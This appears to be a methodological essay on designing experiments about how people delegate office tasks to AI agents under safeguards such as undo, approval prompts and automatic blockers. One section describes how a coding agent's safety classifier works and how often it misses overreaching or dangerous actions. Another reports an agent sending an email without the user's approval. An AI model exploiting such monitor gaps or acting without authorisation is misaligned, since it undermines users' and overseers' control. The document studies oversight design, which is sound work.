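The third question should offer several answers, including software, a person, a recording and "don't know". In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), participants read scripted dialogues that the researchers attributed either to two humans or to a human and an AI companion. When asked afterwards who had produced the replies, 63 of 64 gave the answer that matched the cover story they had been given. That is reassuring, but some may have just repeated it without believing it.

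Labat and colleagues had less success concealing live operators. On a four-point scale, 44.1% of participants had been unaware of the human, 21.2% had strongly suspected one and 5.0% had been certain. The researchers asked the last two groups what clues they had noticed, a useful question for a pilot.

Asking participants directly at the end whether they suspected deception may do less harm than researchers fear. In *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, the researchers told some participants that the study had used deception, then asked about suspicion. This did not increase the suspicion they reported. The paper also notes that suspicious participants in several earlier studies behaved as if the deception had worked, so a suspicious answer does not by itself make someone's choices worthless.

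Many researchers do not ask participants whether they were suspicious. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis by Chester and Lasko of a leading psychology journal's 2017 issues, in which suspicion questions followed only 31 of 348 experimental manipulations. In five of those 31 cases, researchers excluded participants without explaining why they considered them suspicious enough to exclude.

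### Why dropping disbelievers can mislead

Excluding people who did not believe in the agent can make an effect appear where none exists. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped people because of a check made after assignment. The treatment can influence who fails such a check, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

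Suppose that an undo button has no effect on delegation. Two groups of 100 people, one with the button and one without, can delegate up to five risky tasks per person. In each group, ten cautious people delegate one task each, ten bold people delegate all five and the other 80 delegate three, so both groups average 3.00. In the undo group, the cautious people press undo so often that they notice the agent's fixed replies and stop believing in it. In the other group, the bold people notice the replies because they delegate so much. If the experimenter drops everyone who fails a belief check, the averages become 3.22 with undo (290 ÷ 90) and 2.78 without (250 ÷ 90). The button now seems to add 0.44 risky tasks per person, although 10% of each group failed the check.

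Aronow and colleagues also give a way to calculate how large the true effect could be among people who would pass the check in either group. For each group, the experimenter takes the people who passed and trims a share of them equal to:

failure rate in the other group ÷ pass rate in this group

Here the share is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 10 of the 90 people. Trimming the ten highest delegators gives the lowest possible average for the group, and trimming the ten lowest gives the highest. The undo group's average therefore lies between 3.00 and 3.25, and the other group's between 2.75 and 3.00. This puts the effect between 0 and 0.50 tasks. That range includes the true answer but is too wide to be much use, and higher failure rates widen it further.

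The main analysis should therefore keep everyone. Exclusions are safe if they are based on a check, such as a question about how the agent works or how the bonus is calculated, that participants complete before they receive a safeguard.

### Payment

Cheng and colleagues gave each participant a $24 gift card whatever happened, which suits an interview study but means that the agent's mistakes could not reduce anyone's payment. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) put participants' money at risk. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid, from a fixed sum the researchers gave them, for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the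 price and used the tool. Because the bid affected whether participants bought the chance but not the price they paid, they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought it was worth.

Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the success rates had carried over exactly, the chance would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids therefore fell as errors increased, but by less than the value of the chance did. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write the request.

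In an office experiment, a payment rule can cover finished work, uncaught errors and time:

pay = *B* + *bF* − *D* − *cT*

*B* is the guaranteed payment, *b* the bonus per finished task, *F* the number of finished tasks, *D* the total deduction for errors remaining at the end, *c* the charge per minute and *T* the minutes used. The charge applies to time spent working by hand as well as waiting and checking, because otherwise participants could do everything by hand without being charged.

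Suppose that a finished task earns $1 and each minute costs $0.20. The agent takes half a minute and errs on one task in five, and a two-minute check finds 80% of its errors. An uncaught error costs $0.50 in the shared folder and $3 in the customer email. If people make no mistakes by hand and repairs take no time, the average earnings per task are:

| Choice | Shared folder | Customer email |
|---|---|---|
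| Do it by hand (3 minutes) | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Delegate without checking | $0.80 | $0.30 |
| Delegate and check for 2 minutes | $0.48 | $0.38 |

Delegating without checking pays best for the folder task and worst for the email task. A participant who treats every task the same loses money, as a careless or overcautious employee might.

Deductions should come only out of the bonus, so that nobody leaves with less than the guaranteed payment. Gneezy warns that high stakes can make people perform worse and that complicated payment schemes can confuse them, so participants should work through an example before they start. Money works best as an incentive when a task has a checkable answer. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a study that used tasks in which participants had some emotional stake, because someone who does not care about a visual design can simply declare it finished.

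### Who takes part

Students are easy to recruit, but many have never paid a supplier's invoice. Office employees know the work, and developers are more likely to have used agents that act on their own. These differences could matter a good deal, because experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without manual approval about twice as often as newcomers do. The experimenter should ask about experience with agents before assigning safeguards and not assume that a result from students holds for developers.

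Developers may also refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that this had undermined its study of how AI affects programming speed. Its 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. A growing number of developers did not want to join under these conditions. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

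METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, but it thinks the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI. Developers from its earlier study finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing.

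A delegation experiment avoids part of this problem because everyone has an agent and the experimenter supplies the tasks. But developers who dislike approving every action may still quit after learning that they were assigned the approval prompt. The remaining members of that group will then be unusually patient, causing the same bias as dropping disbelievers. METR suggests shorter, more intensive sessions and higher pay, which should help here too. The invitation should also warn everyone that they may have to approve the agent's actions, so that people who object can decline before assignment.

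### Automated respondents

Online panels are cheaper than a laboratory and reach more kinds of people, but some participants may be AI agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys like a human and evaded detection 99.8% of the time. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent that can complete a survey when given the link cannot yet join a panel, build a credible account history and go unnoticed over many studies. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits participants, and another used to advise it.

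A later study funded by Prolific looked for such agents in online survey responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In an earlier test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood replied that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool. The test also cannot show how well the tool detects agents unlike those five.

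The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Human fraud may be the larger problem. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes groups that trade advice on getting into paid surveys and people who buy and sell worker accounts.

Automated respondents would be especially damaging in a delegation experiment, because it is meant to measure people's willingness to trust software, and bots are software themselves. If a safeguard raises delegation by 10 percentage points among humans and has no effect on bots, a sample with 16% bots will show a rise of only 8.4 points. Real participants may also use their own AI tools for tasks they are supposed to do by hand. Anthis and colleagues blocked pasting and recorded clicks to discourage this, and found nobody they needed to exclude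 for it.

Some participants will attack the software. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which paid £2.25 plus a bonus of up to £3, received 293 submissions and removed 35 for violations such as trying to reach the stored solutions. The list of planted errors should therefore stay on the experimenter's server and never be sent to the participant's browser. Supervised sessions on laboratory computers are safer for the main comparison, and an online sample can then show whether the result holds among a wider range of people.

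## Choosing the tasks and scoring their irreversibility

The task list needs both reversible and irreversible tasks, and the two kinds should be alike in every other way. If every irreversible task is also long, difficult and private, participants may keep those tasks for themselves, and the experimenter will not know which property made them reluctant to delegate.

### Building the list

Irreversibility is distinct from the size of the loss, but the two are easily confused because the mistakes people fear most, such as a large payment to the wrong supplier, usually involve both. Suppose the error rates are those in the payment example (errors on one task in five, 80% of them found) and the participant checks only after the agent has acted. On a reversible task she can repair the errors she finds, so $3 errors cost her an average of $0.12 per task (0.2 × 0.2 × $3). On an irreversible task,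 finding an error doesn't help, so $0.50 errors cost her an average of $0.10 per task (0.2 × $0.50), and $3 errors cost $0.60.

The experimenter should therefore include all four combinations of reversible or irreversible tasks with small or large losses. Five tasks of each kind make a list of 20. The loss is simply the deduction printed beside the task. For reversibility, the experimenter can write each task in two versions that differ in one clause:

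| Task | Reversible version | Irreversible version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicate files | The folder keeps deleted files in a bin | The folder erases deleted files at once |
| Update the price sheet | The program keeps earlier versions | The program overwrites the earlier version |
| Shrink the product photos | The program keeps the originals | The program replaces the originals |
| Reset an office tablet | A backup of its contents exists | No backup exists |

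The two versions of a task take equally long, are equally difficult and expose the same information. Nobody else sees the result of either. Each participant gets only one version of a task, because someone who saw both would probably guess what the study is about. The experimenter rotates the versions and deductions across participants so that each task appears equally often in each of its four forms.

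All four examples involve losing data, but office work can go wrong in other ways. A second set can cover tasks that affect outsiders. The mail program might either hold a customer email for ten minutes or send it at once, and a hotel might or might not allow free cancellation. The experimenter should analyse this set separately, since people may care about embarrassment as well as irreversibility.

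Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, took similar care with wording when they asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. They wrote the descriptions in the same tone and at about the same length and level of detail. Each person saw one randomly drawn task per area, which spared them from reading all 45 but left only about 58 answers per task (2,601 ÷ 45). The researchers chose tasks to cover common activities rather than to vary particular properties, so they did not compare individual tasks.

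In one study, respondents wanted less automation when they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling, and more when they had already used AI for the task. Pilot participants should therefore do each office task by hand and rate how pleasant, difficult and private it is. If the two versions of a task get different ratings, the experimenter can rewrite or replace the task.

Each combination needs several tasks. If resetting a tablet were the only irreversible task, people might delegate it because it is dull. Recruiting more participants would not solve this. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that if the analysis ignores differences between tasks, the false positive rate can rise towards 100% as participants are added. The regression for delegation choices should therefore treat the tasks, like the participants,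 as a sample from a larger population.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which lists common errors in experimental design, also warns about fixed task orders and tasks that leave no room for variation. Each participant should see the tasks in a random order, and the experimenter should drop any task that nearly everyone or nearly nobody delegates in the pilot.

### Three ways to ask for a choice

The participant could tick the tasks she wants to delegate, answer yes or no for each one, or state in advance what she would delegate under each safeguard.

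Ticking items on a list is quick and resembles ordinary work, but an unticked box is ambiguous because the participant may have decided to keep the task or may not have read it. Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025), in *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options*, randomly assigned 1,008 people to either select-all lists or yes-or-no questions about job searches, apps, household appliances and attitudes to surveys. The yes-or-no format raised the share of positive answers by 3 to 15 percentage points and lengthened the survey by about 25 seconds.

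Their results also show why blanks are hard to interpret. On the question about apps, 14.9% of people given the tick list left everything blank, and 16.0% of those given yes-or-no questions answered no to everything, so most of the blanks probably meant "no". On the question about job searches, 4.8% of the tick-list group left everything blank, but only 0.8% of the yes-or-no group answered no throughout, so some of those blanks probably came from people who had skipped the question.

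The review *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes* (Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues, 2015) found that yes-or-no questions drew 1.42 times as many positive answers as check-all lists but did not change which items were most popular. Pew Research Center (2019) likewise found that yes-or-no questions added 8 points to estimates of how many people had been victims of crime or mistreatment but left the ranking almost unchanged. Callegaro and colleagues could not tell which format is more accurate, because yes-or-no questions may make people think harder about each item or may simply make them more inclined to say yes.

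These studies asked about facts and opinions, and nobody lost money by answering carelessly, so the difference may be smaller in a delegation experiment. If it is just as large, the yes/no format could hide the effect of a safeguard. Participants who would tick 65% of the tasks might say yes to 92% of them (0.65 × 1.42), leaving little room for an undo button to increase delegation.

In the third method, which economists call the strategy method, participants commit to a choice for every situation that might arise. Each participant says which tasks she would delegate with an undo button, with an approval prompt and with neither. The computer then randomly picks one of these three conditions and carries out her choices for it. Twenty tasks yield 60 decisions per person, and she has a reason to take them all seriously because any of them could be carried out.

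*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviewed 29 comparisons between the strategy method and direct choices, mostly in games where one player responds to another. Sixteen found no difference, four found one and nine were mixed. Every treatment effect found with the strategy method also appeared when people chose directly. However, the size of a response could differ a good deal between the two methods. In one experiment, 42% of players punished a selfish move after seeing it, but none committed in advance to doing so. A later experiment with more than 8,000 participants, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), found no sign that the strategy method changed people's willingness to reward cooperation or reject unfair offers, but the method did reduce choices that the researchers interpreted as mistakes.

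That is encouraging, but risk compensation may depend on people not thinking about it. A participant who sees "with undo" beside "without undo" has to consider whether the button should matter. She might notice that undo cannot restore an erased file, and be more careful than she would have been at work. She might also exaggerate the difference because the experimenter seems to expect one. The software also cannot record how she would have checked the agent's work in the other conditions, since the computer carries out only one.

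The best main measure is therefore a choice for every task under a single, randomly assigned safeguard. Two equally prominent buttons, "I'll do it" and "Give it to the agent", avoid blank answers and keep a habit of saying yes from affecting the choice. Participants should make all 20 choices before seeing any results, so that an early mistake by the agent cannot affect later choices. The strategy method can supplement this measure at the end of the session.

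### Five classes of reversibility

A simple label such as "reversible" leaves room for disagreement about tasks that someone can partly undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the actions of AI agents:

| Class | Meaning | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Find the due date on an invoice |
| R1, restorable | The user can restore the earlier state exactly | Edit a private sheet that keeps earlier versions |
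| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable substitute at a limited, knowable cost | Book a hotel room with a $10 cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Delete an account that only the IT department can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effects or make up for them | Email a confidential price list to customers |

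An action belongs in R1 if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deletion from the folder with a bin meets all three conditions if the participant can open the bin herself, but it belongs in R3 if only an administrator can open it.

Researchers disagree on how to classify sent emails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call them compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* similarly cites a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification as an example of compensation. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of information to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. Their rule suits this experiment better because customers who have seen a price can remember it after the message is deleted.

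The main list is simplest if it uses only R1 and R4, as in the table of paired tasks. R2 and R3 can go into a separate set if the experimenter wants to know how people treat partial recovery. A scale from 0 to 4 would imply that the step from R0 to R1 matters as much as the step from R3 to R4, and there is no reason to think so.

Zhai and colleagues also define a "reversibility ratio" for the set of tools that an agent has for a task:

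reversibility ratio = tools that change nothing or that the user can exactly undo ÷ all available tools

Suppose an office agent can read files, search mail, list customers, create files, rename files, move files to a bin, send emails and make payments. The first six count as safe, so the ratio of safe tools to all tools is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. This ratio is a convenient way to describe a simulated agent, and it should be the same in every group unless the safeguard itself changes which tools are safe.

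The ratio is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool. An agent that reads 50 files and sends one email has the same ratio as one that sends 50 emails. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless expect at least (1 − ratio) × *n* of an agent's *n* actions to be costly or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. In their event-planning example, the ratio was 0.25, which would imply at least six such actions among the first eight, but there were none.

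### Why a task's name is not enough

The same action can belong to different classes in different systems. Experimenters cannot classify closing a browser tab that contains a draft, for example, without knowing where the draft is stored. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from an editor with formatting, and all three recovered the text when the page had saved every change automatically. Because the browsers were run in different ways, these results do not show that one is generally safer.

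How reversible an action is can also depend on timing. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study of the possible effects of actions in phone apps, gives the example of a message that the sender can retract for only two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before it ships, but must return the goods afterwards.

Undoing a change can also destroy work done after it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file to its earlier state erased later edits in all eight cases where someone had made them. If a participant corrects a typing error in the price sheet and then presses undo to reverse the agent's earlier change, she may lose her correction too. The experimenter should either prevent this or warn participants.

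The score applies to a particular action in the simulated office, and the record should state what the action changes, who can reverse it and for how long. A task gets the highest score of any action in it. For example, tidying a folder may involve opening files (R0), moving them (R1) and permanently erasing some (R4), so the whole task is R4.

Scoring actions also helps if people can delegate part of a task. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task people wanted an AI to do, on a scale from "none" to "the entire amount". When respondents described how the AI should work, 66.2% of the answers included a request for help or collaboration, and 48.0% included a request for the AI to do the task itself (some included both). An office experiment could add a button labeled "The agent prepares it and I finish it". A participant who uses it for the customer email delegates the drafting but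 not the irreversible action of sending it.

A task must have the same irreversibility score in both groups, with or without the safeguard. If the undo button were the only way to recover a deleted file, deletion would be R1 for people with the button and R4 for people without it. If both groups then delegated five ordinary deletions and five permanent erasures, the group without the button would appear to have delegated twice as many irreversible tasks, even though both made the same choices. The paired tasks avoid this problem because people without the button can still recover deleted files from the bin by hand. If the design doesn't allow manual recovery, the experimenter can label each task by whether the undo button could reverse it, and use that label for both groups.

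### Checking the scores with independent raters

People who design a task list know what they want each task to represent, so others should check the reversibility class assigned to each one, which can be hard to judge. In *From Interaction to Impact*, pairs of trained annotators classified recorded phone actions into five kinds of reversibility. They agreed in only 55.5% of cases, compared with 95.0% when rating how serious an action's impact was. They saw screenshots and a description, so they often had to guess what the app would allow afterwards.

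Waghmare and Sufi had a similar problem with their own classes. One of them reviewed 148 ratings of agent tools. He chose the same class as the existing list for 75 and a higher one for 67 of the other 73. He kept only one of the 31 tools that the list had rated R1. He mostly approved suggestions from an AI, so this does not measure agreement between independent people. Still, it suggests that R1 is hard to apply when a rater has to imagine who might be watching or who could restore the data.

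A written rubric does not guarantee agreement. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rubric to decide when someone should interrupt an agent. They marked 8, 6 and 15 of its 56 actions, and no action was marked by all three. By contrast, two raters in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed on the cause of 29 of 30 failures. The researchers attribute this agreement to categories based on concrete, observable behaviour, though their raters could also see the correct outcome.

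Raters of office tasks should therefore work in the simulated office itself and answer factual questions:

1. Does the action change anything outside the agent? If not, it is R0.
2. Does it deliver information to an outsider? If so, it is R4.
3. Can the participant restore the earlier state exactly, using only the controls on her screen? If so, it is R1.
4. Can she reach an acceptable substitute at a cost she can know beforehand? If so, it is R2.
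5. Could someone else restore it, or could she do so with enough effort? If so, it is R3, and otherwise R4.

Two people who do not know the hypothesis can each classify all 40 task versions without discussing them. The experimenter then calculates Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 38 of 40 versions and each calls 20 irreversible, observed agreement is 0.95, chance agreement is 0.50 and κ is 0.90. AI models could do a first pass cheaply. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two models rated how far an agent could take over each of 18,796 work tasks and agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to κ, was 0.75). But two models can make the same mistake, so models should not replace human raters.

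Because the office is simulated, the experimenter can settle any remaining disputes about whether an action is reversible by carrying it out and trying to reverse it. Pilot participants should also say which actions they think they could undo, since their beliefs may differ from the assigned classes.

### The study of 20 students using OpenClaw

*Assistant or Actor?* comes closest to separating the effects of irreversibility and stakes. Pochampally, An and Chen studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can handle files and send messages. The 20 participants were computer science undergraduates who knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. They received $20 for sessions of about 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account.

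Everyone completed the same five tasks in the same order, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each one. The table gives the researchers' labels and the average ratings that matter most here:

| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Researchers' label | Success | Trust | Wants agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
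| Recommend one of three internships | Low | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview. Participants trusted it significantly less with the email than with the deadline, the internships and the file check, and they wanted to give approval significantly more for the email than for any other task. The tasks did not differ significantly in how much supervision participants thought the agent needed, how well they understood it beforehand or how much they wanted to verify its work.

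In their written comments, all 20 participants objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret over an action people had not authorised, even if the agent did it well. After the session, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts.

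The researchers conclude that the combination of irreversibility and visibility to others, rather than high stakes alone, seemed to reduce trust. Their main evidence is that the file check had higher stakes than the email, yet participants trusted the agent more with it (3.80 against 3.10) and their demand for approval was much lower (2.40 against 4.65).

The file check does not really test this. Although the researchers labelled it irreversible, the agent only identified a file and looked for missing materials. The student could check its answer before submitting anything, so the agent's action was R0. The email was therefore the only irreversible action in the study and the only one that reached another person. Participants may have objected to its irreversibility, to its visibility or to an agent speaking for them to a professor.

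Other differences between the tasks could also have affected trust. The five tasks cover only four of the 12 possible combinations of privacy risk (two levels), stakes (three) and reversibility (two), and three of those four combinations have a single task each. Both tasks labelled irreversible had moderate privacy risk, and all three labelled reversible had low privacy risk. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some participants may have trusted the agent less because they thought it had done worse. It always came second, when the students were still getting used to the agent.

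The researchers acknowledge the fixed order and say that their design cannot isolate irreversibility. They claim only that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the reaction they saw with the email. That is fair for an agent that gives advice, but the study cannot show how people would react to a reversible high-stakes action, because no task included one. The strongest result is that people want to see an email before it goes out.

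Pochampally, An and Chen recommend a follow-up that varies reversibility and visibility separately while keeping stakes constant. The paired office tasks do this, since each set compares reversible and irreversible versions of the same work.

### Measuring irreversible delegation

An obvious way to summarise a participant's choices is to give reversible tasks a score of 0 and irreversible tasks a score of 1, and then average the scores of the tasks she delegated. This can give the wrong answer even if every task has the right score. Suppose that the list has ten tasks of each kind and that the average participant makes these choices:

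| | Without undo | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible tasks delegated | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Irreversible tasks delegated | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Mean score of delegated tasks | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 |

People with the undo button delegate more than twice as many irreversible tasks, but the mean irreversibility score of the tasks they delegate is lower. An experimenter who reported only the mean would conclude that the button had made them more cautious. The mean falls because the number of reversible tasks they delegate increases even more, and those tasks have low scores. The mean is also undefined for anyone who delegates nothing, and leaving those people out could bias the comparison, just as dropping disbelievers can.

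The experimenter should instead report the delegation rate in each class:

delegation rate = tasks delegated in the class ÷ tasks offered in the class

Here the rate rises by 80 percentage points for reversible tasks and by 30 points for irreversible ones. Someone who delegates nothing has a rate of 0% in both classes and stays in the analysis. The rates also don't depend directly on how many tasks of each kind are on the list. This matters because half of the listed tasks are irreversible, whereas only about 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's usage data appeared to be.

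The delegation rate for irreversible tasks is the main outcome, because the undo button offers no protection there. If that rate rises, the closing question about which actions participants could have reversed helps distinguish risk compensation from a mistaken belief that undo works on those tasks. If only the rate for reversible tasks rises, participants are relying on the button where it works. The rate for irreversible tasks could also fall, since participants who delegate more of the reversible tasks have more time to do the irreversible ones themselves.

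Researchers should also report each rate separately for small and large losses. A 30-point rise that comes entirely from $0.50 tasks is much less worrying than the same rise among $3 tasks.

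## Assigning safeguards at random

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the session, so a later difference in delegation rates comes either from the safeguard or from chance. But a safeguard does several things at once. An approval prompt lets the participant stop a customer email, but it also shows the number of recipients, takes time to answer and can make the email seem dangerous. Any of these could change what people delegate, so the experimenter needs control groups that separate their effects.

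### Six safeguards, from first to last

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who oversaw their agents at four points. They set controls in advance, planned together with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result afterwards. Six common safeguards fit the same timeline:

| Safeguard | What the participant sees | What it can stop | Effort | What she must know before choosing tasks |
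|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | A list of steps, which she can edit before the agent starts | Wrong steps, such as emailing every customer instead of a few | Reading each plan | Nothing starts until she accepts the plan |
| Preview | The exact result before it takes effect | Errors visible in the result | Reading each preview | She will see the result in time to press stop |
| Approval prompt | A question, such as "Send to 48 customers?" | Any action she refuses | Answering each time | Which actions wait for her answer |
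| Automatic blocker | Nothing, or a notice that the software blocked an action | Actions that the software classes as dangerous | None, except after a false alarm | It exists and sometimes misses |
| Delayed execution | A countdown with a cancel button | Errors she notices in time | Going back to look, and a later result | How long she can cancel |
| Undo | A button after the agent has acted | Lasting damage, if the earlier state is recoverable | Finding the error, then a click | Which actions it reverses, and for how long |

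Everyone in the office session already sees the draft email for 5 seconds, so a preview group would have to see more, such as the attached price list open on the screen.

A safeguard can influence a participant's choice of tasks only if she knows about it when she chooses. In this experiment she makes all 20 choices before the agent does anything, so the instructions have to introduce every safeguard. If choices and tasks alternated, she would discover an approval prompt during the first task that triggered one, but she might never discover a silent blocker. A safeguard she learns about after choosing can still affect how carefully she checks.

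Plan review can prevent an error, whereas undo helps only someone who has noticed it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent among 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person had to follow along. Strategy affected how often participants faced problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants' success at intervening in visible ones did not improve to the same degree. Whether participants intervened also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement.

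Chen and colleagues describe the lower rate under plan-based strategies as an association. Differences between runs of the agent may account for some of it. With planted errors, the experimenter can count how many errors occur and, separately, how many of these the participants correct. Suppose two groups, one with plan review and one without, each have 100 planted errors. Plan review removes 40 of them before the agent acts, and participants correct 18 of the other 60. Without plan review, all 100 occur, and participants correct 30. Both groups correct 30% of the errors that occur, but 42 errors remain with plan review and 70 without it. An experimenter who recorded only the correction rate would conclude that plan review had no effect.

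### Automatic blocking as the default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve commands and file changes unless they had chosen another setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans switched on 14 August to "auto mode", which replaces the prompts with an automatic check. People who had set a different default kept it. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and cloud platforms still had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to switch them too. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

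An experiment that tests only approval prompts therefore no longer covers how people usually use one of the main coding agents. The main comparison should have four groups: no safeguard, approval prompt, automatic blocker and undo. The group without a safeguard is also realistic, since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the mechanism. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. An AI classifier checks all other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that these cannot sway its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

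The classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions and sometimes misses ones it should block, and a simulated blocker should do both. In Anthropic's early tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. If false alarms occurred at random, a task of 50 harmless actions would have an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18). In a later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) points out that the other 11% would have gone ahead and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. Participants in the blocker group should learn that it misses some errors. Otherwise the experiment would measure their reaction to a perfect blocker, which no company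 offers.

Plan review is also worth adding if the budget allows a fifth group, because people seem to treat plans differently from permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully for danger, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else.

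### Protection, information, effort and danger

A safeguard reduces the harm an error can do, but it also takes time, may reveal something about the agent's work, and by its presence may make the work seem more or less dangerous. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. If people delegated more with such a display, the experimenter could not tell whether they were responding to the time saved or to the extra confidence.

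The same problem affects a larger experiment on agents. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. Participants could edit the plan in two of the four conditions and had to accept it in the other two. Within each pair, one condition let participants approve or change every action, and the other ran the actions automatically. Everyone had to delegate the same six tasks. He and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, but say only that they "assigned" participants to the conditions.

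The table gives the share of correct results for three of the tasks and the average for all six:

| Task | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change an alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, the original plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Some participants who could edit the plan fixed this by splitting the step. The alarm plan was correct from the start, and participants who edited it tended to make it worse. In the trip task, the plan was good but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out, so control over individual actions helped.

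Involvement also raised participants' workload and lowered their confidence, without making them better at telling good plans from bad ones. People involved at both stages took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten extra minutes. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of more control, more information and more work.

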